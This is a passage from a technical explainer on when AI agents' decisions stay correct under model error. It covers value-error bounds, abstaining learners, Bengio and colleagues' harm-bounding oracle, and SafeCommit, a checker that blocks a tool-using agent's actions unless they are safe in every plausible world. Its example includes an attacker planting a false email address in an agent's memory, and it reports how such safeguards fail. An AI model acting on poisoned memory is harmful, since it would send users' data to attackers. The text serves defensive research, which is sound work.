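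The theorem covers infinitely many models without solving any of them. Every decision that passes its check is stable, but some stable decisions fail it. In the directory example, with an estimate of $p = 0.02$, deleting is worth 2.4 more than archiving. If $p$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.04, the value of deleting could be wrong by 2, so the theorem requires a gap of more than 4. Yet deleting is best across the whole range, because a higher $p$ lowers the values of both deleting and archiving, and the gap between them changes by only 1.6.

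### From transition errors to value errors

An agent's designers are more likely to have a bound on the error in its transition probabilities than in its action values. The usual measure of transition error is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of next states. An error of 0.01 means that if the model gives a 70% chance of reaching some set of states, the true chance is between 69% and 71%.

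Zhu and colleagues convert this error into a bound on value. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent knows them exactly, and that the transition error is at most $\epsilon$ for every state and action. Keep the continuation the same in both models. An error in one transition moves at most a share $\epsilon$ of the probability to the wrong states. Being in the wrong state can cost at most all the reward that remains. After the first of $H$ steps, $H-1$ rewards remain, after the second $H-2$, and so on, so the total error is at most

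$$\epsilon\,\big[(H-1) + (H-2) + \dots + 1\big] \;=\; \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\epsilon.$$

With an error of 0.01 and a horizon of 10, the first transition contributes at most 0.09, the second 0.08, and all transitions together 0.45. The action gap must then exceed 0.9 to guarantee that the choice stays the same. With a horizon of 20, the total is at most 1.9 and the gap must exceed 3.8. In general, if the gap is $g$ and the horizon is $H$, any transition error below $g/\big(H(H-1)\big)$ leaves the choice unchanged.

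| Horizon | Bound on value error at 1% transition error | Gap must exceed | Transition error that a gap of 1 tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | below 5% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.90 | below 1.1% |
| 20 | 1.90 | 3.80 | below 0.26% |
| 50 | 12.25 | 24.5 | below 0.04% |
| 100 | 49.5 | 99 | below 0.01% |

The total reward over 100 steps cannot exceed 100, so at that horizon the bound can certify a choice only if the action is worth nearly 100 more than its rival. With a 1% error, the bound cannot certify any decision from 101 steps onwards. Errors in the rewards also add to the value error, but only in proportion to the horizon, so an error of 0.01 in each reward adds 0.1 over 10 steps.

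Actual errors can come close to these bounds. Zhu and colleagues describe a world that gives a reward of 1 at every step after the first, and a model that wrongly includes a 1% chance, at each transition, of entering a state that gives no reward from then on. The model's value error is 0.44 over 10 steps and 1.79 over 20, close to the bounds of 0.45 and 1.9.

Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that computes its whole plan from the wrong probabilities and then follows it in the true world. Its continuation may therefore differ from the one it would choose with the right probabilities. With rewards of at most 1 at each of $H$ stages, they prove that the loss compared with the best plan is at most

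$$\frac{2}{\epsilon}\Big[H\epsilon - 1 + (1-\epsilon)^H\Big].$$

For a 1% error, the bound is 0.88 with 10 rewards and 3.58 with 20, slightly less than the gaps of 0.9 and 3.8 in the table. Mastin and Jaillet also construct a problem in which the loss reaches the bound. The agent makes only one decision, at the start, between a path with a large expected reward and one with a negligible expected reward. The errors along both paths add up until the two look equally good. A rule based only on the size of the transition error therefore cannot safely accept gaps much smaller than those in the table.

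Many planners have no fixed horizon and discount rewards by a constant factor per step. Mastin and Jaillet's bound for this case is also sensitive to how far ahead the agent looks. If the agent discounts by 0.9 per step, a 1% error can reduce its total reward by at most 1.65 out of a maximum of 10. If it discounts by 0.99, the bound is 99.5 out of a maximum of 100, which rules out almost no loss.

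*First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which small errors compound. An agent can go right for an immediate reward of 1, or left along a chain of states to a delayed reward with a present value of 1.01. In its model, it is certain to reach the end of the chain, so it goes left. In the true world, each step along the chain fails with probability 1%. One step reduces the value of going left to 0.9999, which is below 1. Ten steps reduce it to 0.91 and a hundred to 0.37, at which point the agent would do better by choosing between left and right at random. The half-gap theorem would not have certified the decision to go left, since the gap was only 0.01.

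The quadratic growth comes from assuming that an agent can lose all the remaining reward after one wrong turn. In many environments the agent can recover, and it then tolerates far more model error. Zhu and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that replaces the maximum remaining reward with the difference in continuation value between the best and worst possible states. If that difference never exceeds 1, each transition adds at most 0.01 to the value error. The error over 20 steps is then at most 0.19 instead of 1.9, and a gap above 0.38 is enough to keep the choice the same.

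### Why the size of the error is not enough

As the first section described, Zhu and colleagues found that a tiny error can reverse a near tie and that a huge error can leave every value exactly right. Both results have short proofs.

A model error of any size above zero can reverse an agent's choice if two actions are close enough in value. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, each of which may lead to a state with a reward of 1. The first succeeds with probability 50%, and the model's estimate is correct. The second succeeds with probability 49.5%, but the model's estimate is 50.5%. The transition error is 0.01, and the agent picks the worse action, which lowers its expected reward by only 0.005.

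In the opposite case, each state has two features, one that determines the reward and one that has no effect on anything. The model predicts the first feature perfectly and always gets the second wrong. The states it predicts therefore never occur, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, yet the model assigns the correct value to every policy. For example, a model of the file system that always predicted the wrong timestamp for a log entry would be harmless if nothing depended on the timestamp.

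A third example by Zhu and colleagues has three actions, with success probabilities of 25%, close to 25%, and 75%. The same imperfect model is accurate enough to justify replacing the first action with the third, but not with the second. Whether a model is accurate enough therefore depends on which actions the agent is comparing.

### Computing exact ranges

The half-gap theorem gives a sufficient margin, whereas the optimality ranges of linear programming are exact. Tan and Hartman (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters*, compute exact ranges for policies whose rewards depend linearly on uncertain costs or prices. For each state and each alternative action, let $c$ be the value lost by taking that action once instead of the one the policy prescribes. Let $\rho$ be the relative error in an estimated cost, and $b$ the rate at which the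 loss changes with $\rho$. The policy remains optimal as long as

$$c + b\rho \ge 0 \quad \text{for every state and every alternative action.}$$

The number $c$ corresponds to the reduced cost in a linear program, and the ends of the range come from the same ratios, $-c/b$.

Tan and Hartman's example is a shop that sells an item for 150 dollars and can hold three at a time. Demand in each period is equally likely to be zero, one or two items. The manager estimates that placing an order costs 40 dollars and that each backlogged item incurs a penalty of 100 dollars, but is unsure of both figures. Under these estimates, the best policy is to order back up to three items when stock is at one or below, and otherwise to order nothing. This policy remains optimal if the ordering cost is up to 46% lower or 4% higher than estimated, a range of about 21.70 to 41.70 dollars. The penalty can be up to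 3% lower, or higher by any amount. If both figures can be wrong at once, the policy tolerates an error of about 1.7% in each, which Tan and Hartman round to 2%.

A near-tie in one state causes this fragility. With one item in stock, ordering two more is worth only 0.85 dollars more than ordering nothing, out of a total value of 858.50 dollars. The action gap is 5.50 dollars when the shop is empty and 34.50 dollars when it has two items. A test that required the whole policy to be stable would stop the agent even when its current decision was not close, because of a 0.1 percent difference in another state.

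The tolerance applies when each cost has one true value that never changes. Tan and Hartman prove that if the errors may vary over time, the tolerance stays the same or shrinks. Under mild assumptions, it shrinks in problems like this one, where the closest alternative changes the stock level at which the shop reorders.

Li and colleagues leave costs out of the perturbation set and vary only the transition probabilities, because they regard the cost function as mostly the user's choice. That is reasonable for a cost that expresses a preference, but the shop's ordering cost is a fact about the world, and the manager may be wrong about it.

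Exact ranges are harder to compute for transition probabilities than for rewards. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, but the probabilities of successive transitions multiply, so the thresholds are generally curved. *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* (2024) offers a method for finding exactly which parameter values satisfy a given inequality in a Markov reward process, which is a decision process with a fixed policy. Because the policy is fixed, the inequality concerns how much that policy achieves, not whether the agent would still choose it.

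*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the policy fixed, but varies the model of the agent's sensors. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent sees only noisy signals of the state. One motivating case is a NASA rover whose sensors may degrade or differ from what engineers assumed before launch. Given a policy and a minimum acceptable value, the algorithm searches for the largest deviation in the observation probabilities for which the policy still guarantees that value.

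Allowing a larger deviation can never raise the worst-case value, so the algorithm can close in on the limit by repeatedly halving an interval. It computes the worst-case value for one deviation, then tries a larger one if the policy stayed above the threshold and a smaller one if it did not. In one variant, the deviation depends only on the state and the action and stays the same throughout, as with a miscalibrated camera. In the other, it may also depend on what has happened so far, which gives an imagined adversary more freedom but makes the worst case easier to compute. Kraske and colleagues show that the computation time grows polynomially with the size of the problem in this second variant, compared with at most exponentially when the deviation stays fixed. Their implementations handle problems with tens of thousands of states.

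A policy can pass this check even though another would earn more with the degraded sensors, and it can fail the check while remaining the best available. The methods differ in what they preserve:

| Method | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pokou | action values, by up to $\varepsilon$ | the action, in states with a gap above $2\varepsilon$ |
| Tan and Hartman | costs and prices | the whole policy, and so the action in every state |
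| *Exact sensitivity analysis* | parameters of a process with a fixed policy | an inequality about value |
| Kraske and colleagues | sensor model | value above a threshold, for a fixed policy |
| Mastin and Jaillet | transition probabilities | neither, but the loss has an upper limit |

### Certificates for the actions of learned policies

Many learned policies, such as neural networks that play video games from images, contain no explicit world model that an analyst could vary. Researchers have instead certified that single actions stay the same under changes to the network's input or training data. CROP and COPA, both from 2022, are early examples of such methods.

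CROP adds random noise to an observation many times and averages the resulting action values. These averages change only gradually as the observation changes, so the gap between the two highest determines how far the observation can move before the action might change. COPA protects against tampering with the training data. It divides the recorded episodes into separate groups, trains one policy on each group and lets the policies vote. Adding or removing one episode affects only one policy, which can reduce the leading action's margin by at most two votes, so the half-gap argument applies to votes as it does to values. If 35 of 50 policies vote for one action and 15 for another, the first action still leads after any nine such changes, but ten could produce a tie.

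An and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to predicted costs, for planners that work from blurred or otherwise altered images. In all of these methods, the uncertainty is in what the agent sees or in what it learned from. None certifies that an action would remain best if the environment responded to it differently than the agent expects.

### Acting only when the advantage exceeds the error

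Zhu and colleagues certify actions against errors in the world model. They compare a candidate behaviour with a reference behaviour using their acceptance rule from the first section, which requires the predicted advantage to exceed the possible error. Both behaviours stay fixed while the world varies, so the rule establishes that the candidate beats the reference in every plausible world, but not that it beats every other option.

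Zhu and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds with 16 states, four actions and horizons of 4, 8 and 12. In each world, a model learned the transition probabilities from samples and predicted whether a proposed change of action would improve on the reference. The researchers could compute the true result exactly, but the rule did not use it. Across 11,520 requests, accepting every change with a positive predicted advantage made the true expected return worse in 5.10% of cases. Requiring the predicted advantage to exceed the error bound reduced this to 0.30%.

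The experiment is good evidence that comparing the gap with the error filters out most mistakes that come from trusting a model too much. But its conditions were favourable, with tiny worlds, known rewards and a separate set of 80 worlds for auditing the model's errors. Harm meant a lower score on the objective, so the result doesn't cover harms that the objective leaves out. The strictest form of the certificate, which follows directly from the theorems, sometimes rejected every proposal when the agent had few samples.

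Closer decisions take more evidence to settle. Under Zhu and colleagues' lower bound, an agent needs at least 17 trials to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 40% with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction, and at least 1,650 to distinguish 51% from 49%. The bound follows an inverse-square law, so halving the difference quadruples the number of trials. In their simulations, the measured exponent was 2.014, close to the predicted 2. An agent that responds to an unstable decision by investigating may therefore need the most trials for the closest decisions, where it has the least to gain.

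Longer horizons require more samples because the transition probabilities must be more accurate. Suppose the learned model happens to be exact, and the agent needs 95% confidence in an advantage of 1 in a world with 16 states and four actions. By Zhu and colleagues' general formula, about 5,700 samples for each pair of state and action are enough at a horizon of 4. At a horizon of 12, the formula gives about 684,000. One audit can serve many decisions as long as the world stays the same. In one of their tests, a single audit that covered 200 later comparisons needed 664 samples, while a fresh audit for each comparison would have needed 350,400 in total.

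The samples also have to include the actions the agent is choosing between, because an agent can predict the results of its usual actions correctly and still have an inaccurate model of actions it has never taken. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an agent whose model correctly predicts that its usual action earns nothing. The model also predicts that a second action earns nothing, so the agent never tries it. The second action's true chance of success could be anything from 0 to 1, and more experience with the usual action would never reveal it. An agent cannot test an irreversible action, such as deleting a directory, a few thousand times, so the error bound for that action has to come from another source.

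Most agents also replan after every step, so they may not follow the continuation that a calculation assumed. The section after next discusses how this affects the stability of a first step. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring each proposed action against the same reference policy. In every state, the agent departs from the reference only if the action's advantage, assuming a return to the reference afterwards, exceeds the error bound. They prove that an agent that applies this rule at every step does at least as well as the reference in expectation, if the bounds hold in all states at once.

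The guarantee also requires an estimate of what happens after the agent stops looking ahead. If a planner simulates five steps and then scores the state it has reached, any error in that score adds to the value error. Zhu and colleagues point out that a score with no error bound provides no guarantee about what happens after those steps, whether it is a learned value estimate or a score that a language model gives to unfinished reasoning.

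## When does agreement across models guarantee that an action is safe?

An action gap larger than the possible error shows that an action is the best one available, but not that it is safe. Agreement across models can establish safety as well, if the models agree on safety itself. The argument has three premises:

1. *Coverage of the truth:* the true world is one of the models in the perturbation set.
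2. *Correct judgement:* if the agent judges an action safe in a model, the action really would be safe if that model were true.
3. *Safety invariance:* the agent judges the action safe in every model in the set.

The action is therefore safe in the true world, even if the agent does not know which model is true or how probable each one is.

Every model has to agree that the action is safe. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee of wise people with different theories of the world, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which one. A majority vote could overrule that person. But if even the member who predicts the most harm finds the risk acceptable, the true risk must be acceptable too.

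In the directory example, archiving keeps the risk of losing needed files within the owner's 1% limit for every $p$. The guarantee could still fail in two ways. First, the perturbation set varies only $p$, so it leaves out a world in which the archive server is about to break down. Second, the agent's safety rule might count every archived file as recoverable, although the company erases its archive after 30 days. In both cases the agent would judge archiving safe in every model, but the owner could lose the files.

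### Replacing "safe" with "best"

The argument is still valid if "safe" is replaced with "best". If the true world is in the set, the agent ranks the actions correctly in each model, and one action is best in every model, then that action is best in the true world. The stability test checks the third premise, that one action is best in every model. The argument then shows that the action is optimal. Showing that it is safe requires another premise, that the best action in the true world is safe.

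Agreement across models does not guarantee that an action is safe when every option is unsafe. Suppose a disk is about to fill up, and the agent can only delete directory A or directory B. The owner accepts at most a 1% chance of deleting files that someone needs. Across the models, that chance is between 3% and 5% for A and between 8% and 10% for B, and either loss would be equally bad. Deleting A is the best option in every model, but it exceeds the owner's limit in all of them. A check for safety invariance would approve neither deletion.

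The premise can also be false when safe options exist, as the second row of this table shows for the original directory.

| Range of $p$ | Best action | Stable? | Safe in every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.005 | delete | yes | delete, archive, ask |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | delete | yes | archive, ask |
| 0 to 0.10 | delete or archive | no | archive, ask |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | archive | yes | archive, ask |

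With $p$ between 0.02 and 0.04, the stability test lets the agent delete the files at two to four times the risk the owner accepts. With $p$ between 0 and 0.10, the test stops the agent, even though archiving is safe across that range. An agent that first removed every action that is unsafe in some model, and then consulted its objective, would archive in the last three cases. This safety check can therefore be either stricter or more permissive than the stability test. A later section explains how an objective can rank harmful actions first in every model.

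### Learners that answer only when every hypothesis agrees

Machine-learning researchers have proved versions of this argument for programs that sort inputs into classes. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns a class to every possible input. One of these hypotheses is right for every input. The learner discards every hypothesis that gets a training example wrong, and the remaining hypotheses form the *version space*. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) study a learner that classifies a new input only if all hypotheses in the version space assign it the same class, and otherwise abstains. If the training examples contain no errors, the right hypothesis always remains, so the learner never misclassifies an input. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* traces work on such error-free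 learners back to 1988.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other rule that guarantees zero errors can answer more often. Suppose another rule answers an input on which two remaining hypotheses disagree. Both hypotheses fit all the data, so either could be correct, and the answer is wrong if the hypothesis that contradicts it is the correct one. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) notes that the highest possible share of inputs answered is therefore the probability that all remaining hypotheses agree on the next input.

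*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies the same principle to translating questions into database queries. The system learns from questions paired with queries, without being told which word corresponds to which symbol. From the examples "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", it can derive the query for "area of Ohio" by taking the second query, subtracting the first and adding the third. Every word-to-symbol mapping that fits the three examples gives this result. If the true mapping is among those the system considers, every answer it gives is correct, even if an adversary chooses the questions.

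There are usually infinitely many mappings to check. Khani and colleagues show that comparing two of them, chosen at random in a suitable way, is enough, because if any mappings in the set disagree, those two will disagree with probability 1. This shortcut depends on the linear structure of their problem. In the directory example, the decision is unstable, but about a quarter of the time two values of $p$ drawn at random from the range 0 to 0.10 would both favour deleting.

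An agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, so its future inputs may not resemble its training data. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) presents a learning framework for this problem, called KWIK. An adversary chooses every input, and the learner must either answer accurately or reply "I don't know". It sees the correct answer after each "I don't know", but it can give that reply only a limited number of times.

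The simplest KWIK algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses and answers only when all of them agree. Every "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so an algorithm that starts with $N$ hypotheses gives this reply at most $N-1$ times. In one example, a bar has ten regulars, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there unless a certain other regular is there to prevent it. There are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 89 times before learning to predict fights. Memorising the outcome for every possible group of guests could take 1,024 such replies.

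### The price is abstention

How often a learner must abstain depends on how many hypotheses it starts with and how much data it has. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with $N$ hypotheses and $m$ independent training examples, the learner answers at least a share

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(N \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

of new inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 100 hypotheses and $\delta = 0.05$, this guarantees answers to 28% of inputs after 100 examples, 93% after 1,000 and 99% after 10,000.

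With infinitely many hypotheses, a learner that answers only when they all agree may have no guarantee of answering a useful share of inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and each hypothesis is a straight line that separates the classes. On each side, the hypotheses agree only inside a polygon whose corners are training examples. The polygon touches the arc only at those corners, so a new input almost never falls inside it, and the learner abstains on practically everything however much data it has. For less contrived data, such as points from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, they do guarantee a useful share of answers.

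When a hazard is rare, an agent that requires unanimity among its hypotheses may have to abstain on many safe actions. Suppose the agent knows that exactly one of 100 directories is still in use, and has found that 40 of them are not. Each of the other 60 is in use under one remaining hypothesis and unused under the other 59, so the agent has to abstain on all 60. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) reports that the star number determines the best abstention rate a learner can guarantee for every distribution of inputs. The star number is the size of the largest pattern of this kind, in which each input has its own hypothesis that differs from a common baseline only on that input.

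Learning without any mistakes can take far more feedback than learning with a few. Suppose deletion is safe only if certain conditions hold, and the agent has to learn which of $n$ candidate conditions matter. According to Li, Littman and Walsh, a learner that may make mistakes will make at most $n+1$ of them. A KWIK learner may have to reply "I don't know" a number of times that grows in proportion to $2^{n/2}$, which doubles with every two added conditions. Random outcomes also increase the number of observations needed. By their formula, about 18,400 observations are enough to estimate a probability such as $p$ to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

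Khani and colleagues tested their system on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. It gave complete queries for 59% of the test questions, and all of them were correct. The best earlier system they cite reached 91.1% on both precision and recall. The theorem's assumptions did not hold for this data, so the proof did not guarantee the perfect score. The system answered only about 165 questions, and getting all of them right is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.8%.

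### When the truth may be missing from the set

A learner that waits for unanimity can be confidently wrong if the right hypothesis is missing. With only two possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", the KWIK algorithm described above would never detect this. It sees the correct answer only after it replies "I don't know", which it does only when its remaining hypotheses disagree. Each answer then has at least one hypothesis behind it, so at least one remains whichever answer is correct. Once the remaining hypotheses agree on every input, the algorithm never replies "I don't know" again and is never shown another correct answer.

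In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) illustrate this weakness of KWIK learning with an old parable about a classifier that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in the training pictures were in sunshine and all the American ones were under cloud, so the classifier learned to detect brightness. If a KWIK learner had one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness, its hypotheses would conflict when it was shown an American tank on a sunny day, and it would ask for the correct label. A learner with only the brightness hypothesis would call the tank Soviet without asking. Taylor and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that the set contains a correct hypothesis, and they conclude that highly capable systems could not use such frameworks in the real world without significant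 further work.

The assumption can be weakened, but this also weakens the guarantee. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) allows for the possibility that every hypothesis makes some mistakes. Under certain statistical conditions, a learner that may abstain can match the best hypothesis in its set, but that hypothesis may be unsafe. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) extends KWIK to environments that the learner cannot represent exactly. Taylor and colleagues point out that this version may require an exponential number of answers from the user, even for linear hypotheses. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026), which presents a recent version of the unanimity rule for image classification, states that the guarantee certifies agreement among the permitted classifiers and that separate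 conditions determine whether agreement implies correctness.

*Consensus sampling* instead assumes that at least $s$ of the generative models in a group are safe. The method, described in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), draws an answer from a randomly chosen model, accepts it with a probability that depends on how the models' output distributions overlap, and abstains after a fixed number of rejections. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), notes that the method does not need a definition of a safe response but assumes that the safe models outnumber the unsafe ones.

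Bengio and colleagues also require the true theory to be among the candidates, and they calculate how large the set must be to retain it. Their agent gives each theory a prior probability, updates it on the data and ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If this fraction is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory never leaves the set. The highest risk of harm predicted by any theory in the set is then an upper limit on the true risk. The proof requires a positive prior for the true theory but does not require independent data.

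A set large enough for this guarantee can leave the agent with almost no permitted actions. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a single payout is too high. With 1,024 equally likely theories and $\delta = 5\%$, the fraction must be below 0.005%, so the set keeps very improbable theories. When the fraction was close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely triggered an explosion but earned little. The safeguard rejected few actions when the fraction was close to 1, and explosions were frequent.

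The experiment also shows how small risks add up. One safeguard was given the true theory and allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of explosion. Explosions were still common, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk will lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

### SafeCommit: acting only with a certificate

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) is the closest match to the argument from safety invariance. It proposes placing a checking program between the outside world and a language-model agent that stores memories and uses tools. The program releases an action only if it is safe in every plausible world, where a world is one interpretation of the facts that matter for safety.

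In their example, a user asks an agent to delete some temporary files and email a completion note. The agent's memory lists a directory it may clear and an approved address for the note. Both records could be correct. But someone may since have turned the directory into a link to shared results, which would make deleting unsafe, or an attacker may have planted the address, which would make sending unsafe. As long as all three possibilities are plausible, the agent may neither delete nor send.

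The check works as follows:

1. *Propose worlds.* The program assembles candidate worlds from memories, observations, tool results and policies. A language model may suggest some of them.
2. *Filter them.* It removes worlds that contradict hard evidence, such as impossible timestamps. It gives each of the others a score for how badly it fits the evidence, and drops those above a threshold.
3. *Merge them.* It treats worlds as one if they agree on which of the available actions are safe.
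4. *Look for a certificate.* An action receives a certificate if it is safe in every remaining world. If several actions qualify, the program can choose the one with the highest reward after a penalty for side effects.
5. *Probe or fall back.* If no action qualifies, the program runs a low-risk check, or *probe*, and starts again. If no probe is worth its cost or the budget runs out, it waits, refers the decision to a person or gives up.

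The program sets the threshold using past cases in which the true world is known. It scores the true world in each case and sorts the scores. For a target risk of $\alpha = 5\%$ and 2,000 cases, the threshold is the 1,901st smallest score. If a new case resembles the old ones, the score of its true world is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. This is a form of *conformal prediction*. Taylor and colleagues considered this method in 2016 and found 95% reliability insufficient where even one error could be very harmful.

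Merging worlds that have the same safe actions does not affect the certificate, which depends only on which actions are safe in each world. With three available actions, there are at most eight combinations of safe and unsafe actions, however many worlds the program starts with. The agent therefore does not need a complete model of its surroundings. Before deleting a directory, for example, it has to consider who owns the files and whether it can restore them, but it can usually ignore details that do not affect safety.

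The program chooses the probe expected to eliminate the most worlds that block a certificate, relative to the resources the probe uses. In the example, checking whether the directory is a link could allow the deletion, and looking up the recipient could allow the email. Asking the user "are you sure?" might not establish either fact.

### The bound on unsafe commitments

Akewar and Ranjan derive a limit on the probability that the agent commits to an unsafe action. Assume that the program judges safety correctly in each world. If the true world is among those it retains, any action with a certificate is safe, so an unsafe commitment requires the true world to be absent. There are two ways in which this can happen. With probability $\beta$, the program never proposes the true world. With probability $1-\beta$ it does propose it, and then the chance that the threshold removes it is at most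 $\alpha$. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe commitment}) \;\le\; \beta + (1-\beta)\,\alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.10$, the limit is $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.145$, or 14.5%. Most of it comes from worlds the program never proposed, so even a perfect threshold could not bring the limit below 10%.

Mistakes about safety would raise the limit further. If, in a share $\gamma$ of cases, the program retains the true world but still approves an action that is unsafe in it, the same reasoning gives a limit of $\beta + (1-\beta)\alpha + \gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.03$, the limit rises to 17.5%.

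The bound counts all cases, including those in which the agent does not act, so an agent that acted in only 10% of cases could satisfy a 5% bound even if half of its actions were unsafe. Soundness, as the first section defined it, is the rate of harm among only the decisions that pass the test. El-Yaniv and Wiener similarly measure risk only over the inputs that the learner answers.

The guarantee also covers only a single commitment. If an agent makes 20 commitments, each with an independent 5% risk of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 64%. Keeping the total risk at 5% would mean limiting each commitment to 0.25%, and a valid threshold would then require at least 399 past cases with a known true world. A limit of one in a million would require almost a million cases. Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing a risk budget among commitments in this way, but they list as an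 open problem the development of guarantees that account for repeated commitments and adaptive probing.

### What the simulation found

Akewar and Ranjan tested the method in a simulation, not with a working language model. Each episode had three to six candidate worlds and three possible actions, and the agent's memory was outdated, contradictory, planted by an attacker or based on permissions that had changed. Each of the ten runs used 2,000 episodes to set the threshold at $\alpha = 5\%$ and another 4,000 for testing. The last column below is the rate of unsafe commitments divided by the share of episodes in which the agent acted.

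| Method | Unsafe commitments, share of all episodes | Episodes in which the agent acted | Unsafe share of actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-scoring world | 41.2% | 100% | 41.2% |
| Fall back if close scores conflict | 19.2% | 67.3% | 28.5% |
| Check one world at random, then act | 4.8% | 100% | 4.8% |
| Certificate without probes | 2.5% | 47.2% | 5.3% |
| Certificate with up to two probes | 2.6% | 100% | 2.6% |

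The certificate alone reduces unsafe commitments from 41.2% to 2.5%, partly because the agent acts in fewer than half of the episodes. Among the actions it does take, 5.3% are unsafe, slightly more than with a single random check and no certificate. Adding probes, an average of 0.55 per episode, lets the agent act in every episode and halves the unsafe share of its actions. Most of the improvement over acting on one world therefore comes from looking for more evidence before acting. The certificate helps direct that search, especially when memories contradict each other. In those episodes, unsafe commitments fell from 8.2% with a random check to 1.2% with the full method.

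These results depend on favourable conditions. The researchers specified by hand which actions were safe in each world, and probes always returned the right answer. In the main experiment, the true world was always among the candidates, so $\beta$ was zero.

In an appendix, Akewar and Ranjan left the true world out of some episodes and changed nothing else. The bounds below use the formula above, so they are slightly tighter than the paper's rounded-up bound, $\alpha + \beta$.

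| True world missing | Unsafe commitments | Bound | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 2.0% | 3.9% | 6.9% | 0% |
| 5.0% | 6.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
| 10.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 0% |

The bound held, but the agent never fell back, even in the tenth of episodes where the true world was missing from the candidates. The remaining candidates could all support the same wrong action, which then received a certificate. If the error rate in the other episodes stayed at 2.6%, roughly three quarters of the episodes missing the true world ended in an unsafe commitment.

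Calibration cannot reveal this problem, because the threshold only sorts worlds the program has already proposed. Estimating $\beta$ requires a separate audit of which dangerous possibilities the program fails to propose. Akewar and Ranjan also outline, but did not test, a stricter certificate. An action would keep it only if the action remained safe when the memories and tool results themselves were perturbed.

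## Can the same first step be best in every model and still be a bad choice?

It can, if the best continuation differs from model to model and the agent cannot find out in time which model is true. The first section defined decision stability using a single value for each action in each model, $V_m(a)$. When an agent takes several steps, this value depends on what the agent does afterwards. A planner that solves the models one at a time assumes the best continuation for each, as if the agent would know which continuation to use.

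### Sharing a plan and sharing a first step

Let a plan $\pi$ specify the agent's first action and its response to everything it might observe later. Suppose that one plan, $\pi^*$, is at least as good as every other plan in every model. Give each model $m$ any probability $w_m$, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Multiplying $V_m(\pi^*) \ge V_m(\pi)$ by $w_m$ and adding over the models gives

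$$\sum_m w_m V_m(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \sum_m w_m V_m(\pi) \quad \text{for every plan } \pi.$$

The plan $\pi^*$ therefore has the highest expected value whatever the probabilities are, so the agent doesn't need to estimate them. This is a form of the *sure-thing principle*: if you would make the same choice whether or not something is true, you can make that choice without knowing whether it is true.

The proof assumes that the choice of plan does not affect the probabilities of the models. Charlow writes in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, "If modus ponens is valid, you should take up smoking". Someone might decide to smoke because they would enjoy smoking more than not smoking, whether or not they get cancer. This reasoning ignores that smoking makes cancer more likely.

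Now split each plan into a first action $a$ and a continuation $c$. If the models share only the best first action, $a^*$, then all we know is that

$$\max_c V_m(a^*, c) \;\ge\; \max_c V_m(b, c) \quad \text{for every action } b \text{ and every model } m.$$

Averaging the left-hand side over the models gives the value of $a^*$ to an agent that learns the true model straight after its first step. An agent that doesn't learn it must follow one continuation in all the models, so $a^*$ is worth only

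$$\max_c \sum_m w_m V_m(a^*, c) \;\le\; \sum_m w_m \max_c V_m(a^*, c).$$

The difference between the two sides can be large enough to make $a^*$ worse than its rivals.

### The junction

Suppose an agent can either take a side path worth 2 or go to a junction, where it must choose between a left door and a right door. The correct door is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth −100. The correct door is on the left in one model and on the right in the other. Going to the junction is worth 10 in both models, so it passes the stability test with an action gap of 8.

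If each model has an even chance of being true and the agent learns nothing more, the junction is actually worth

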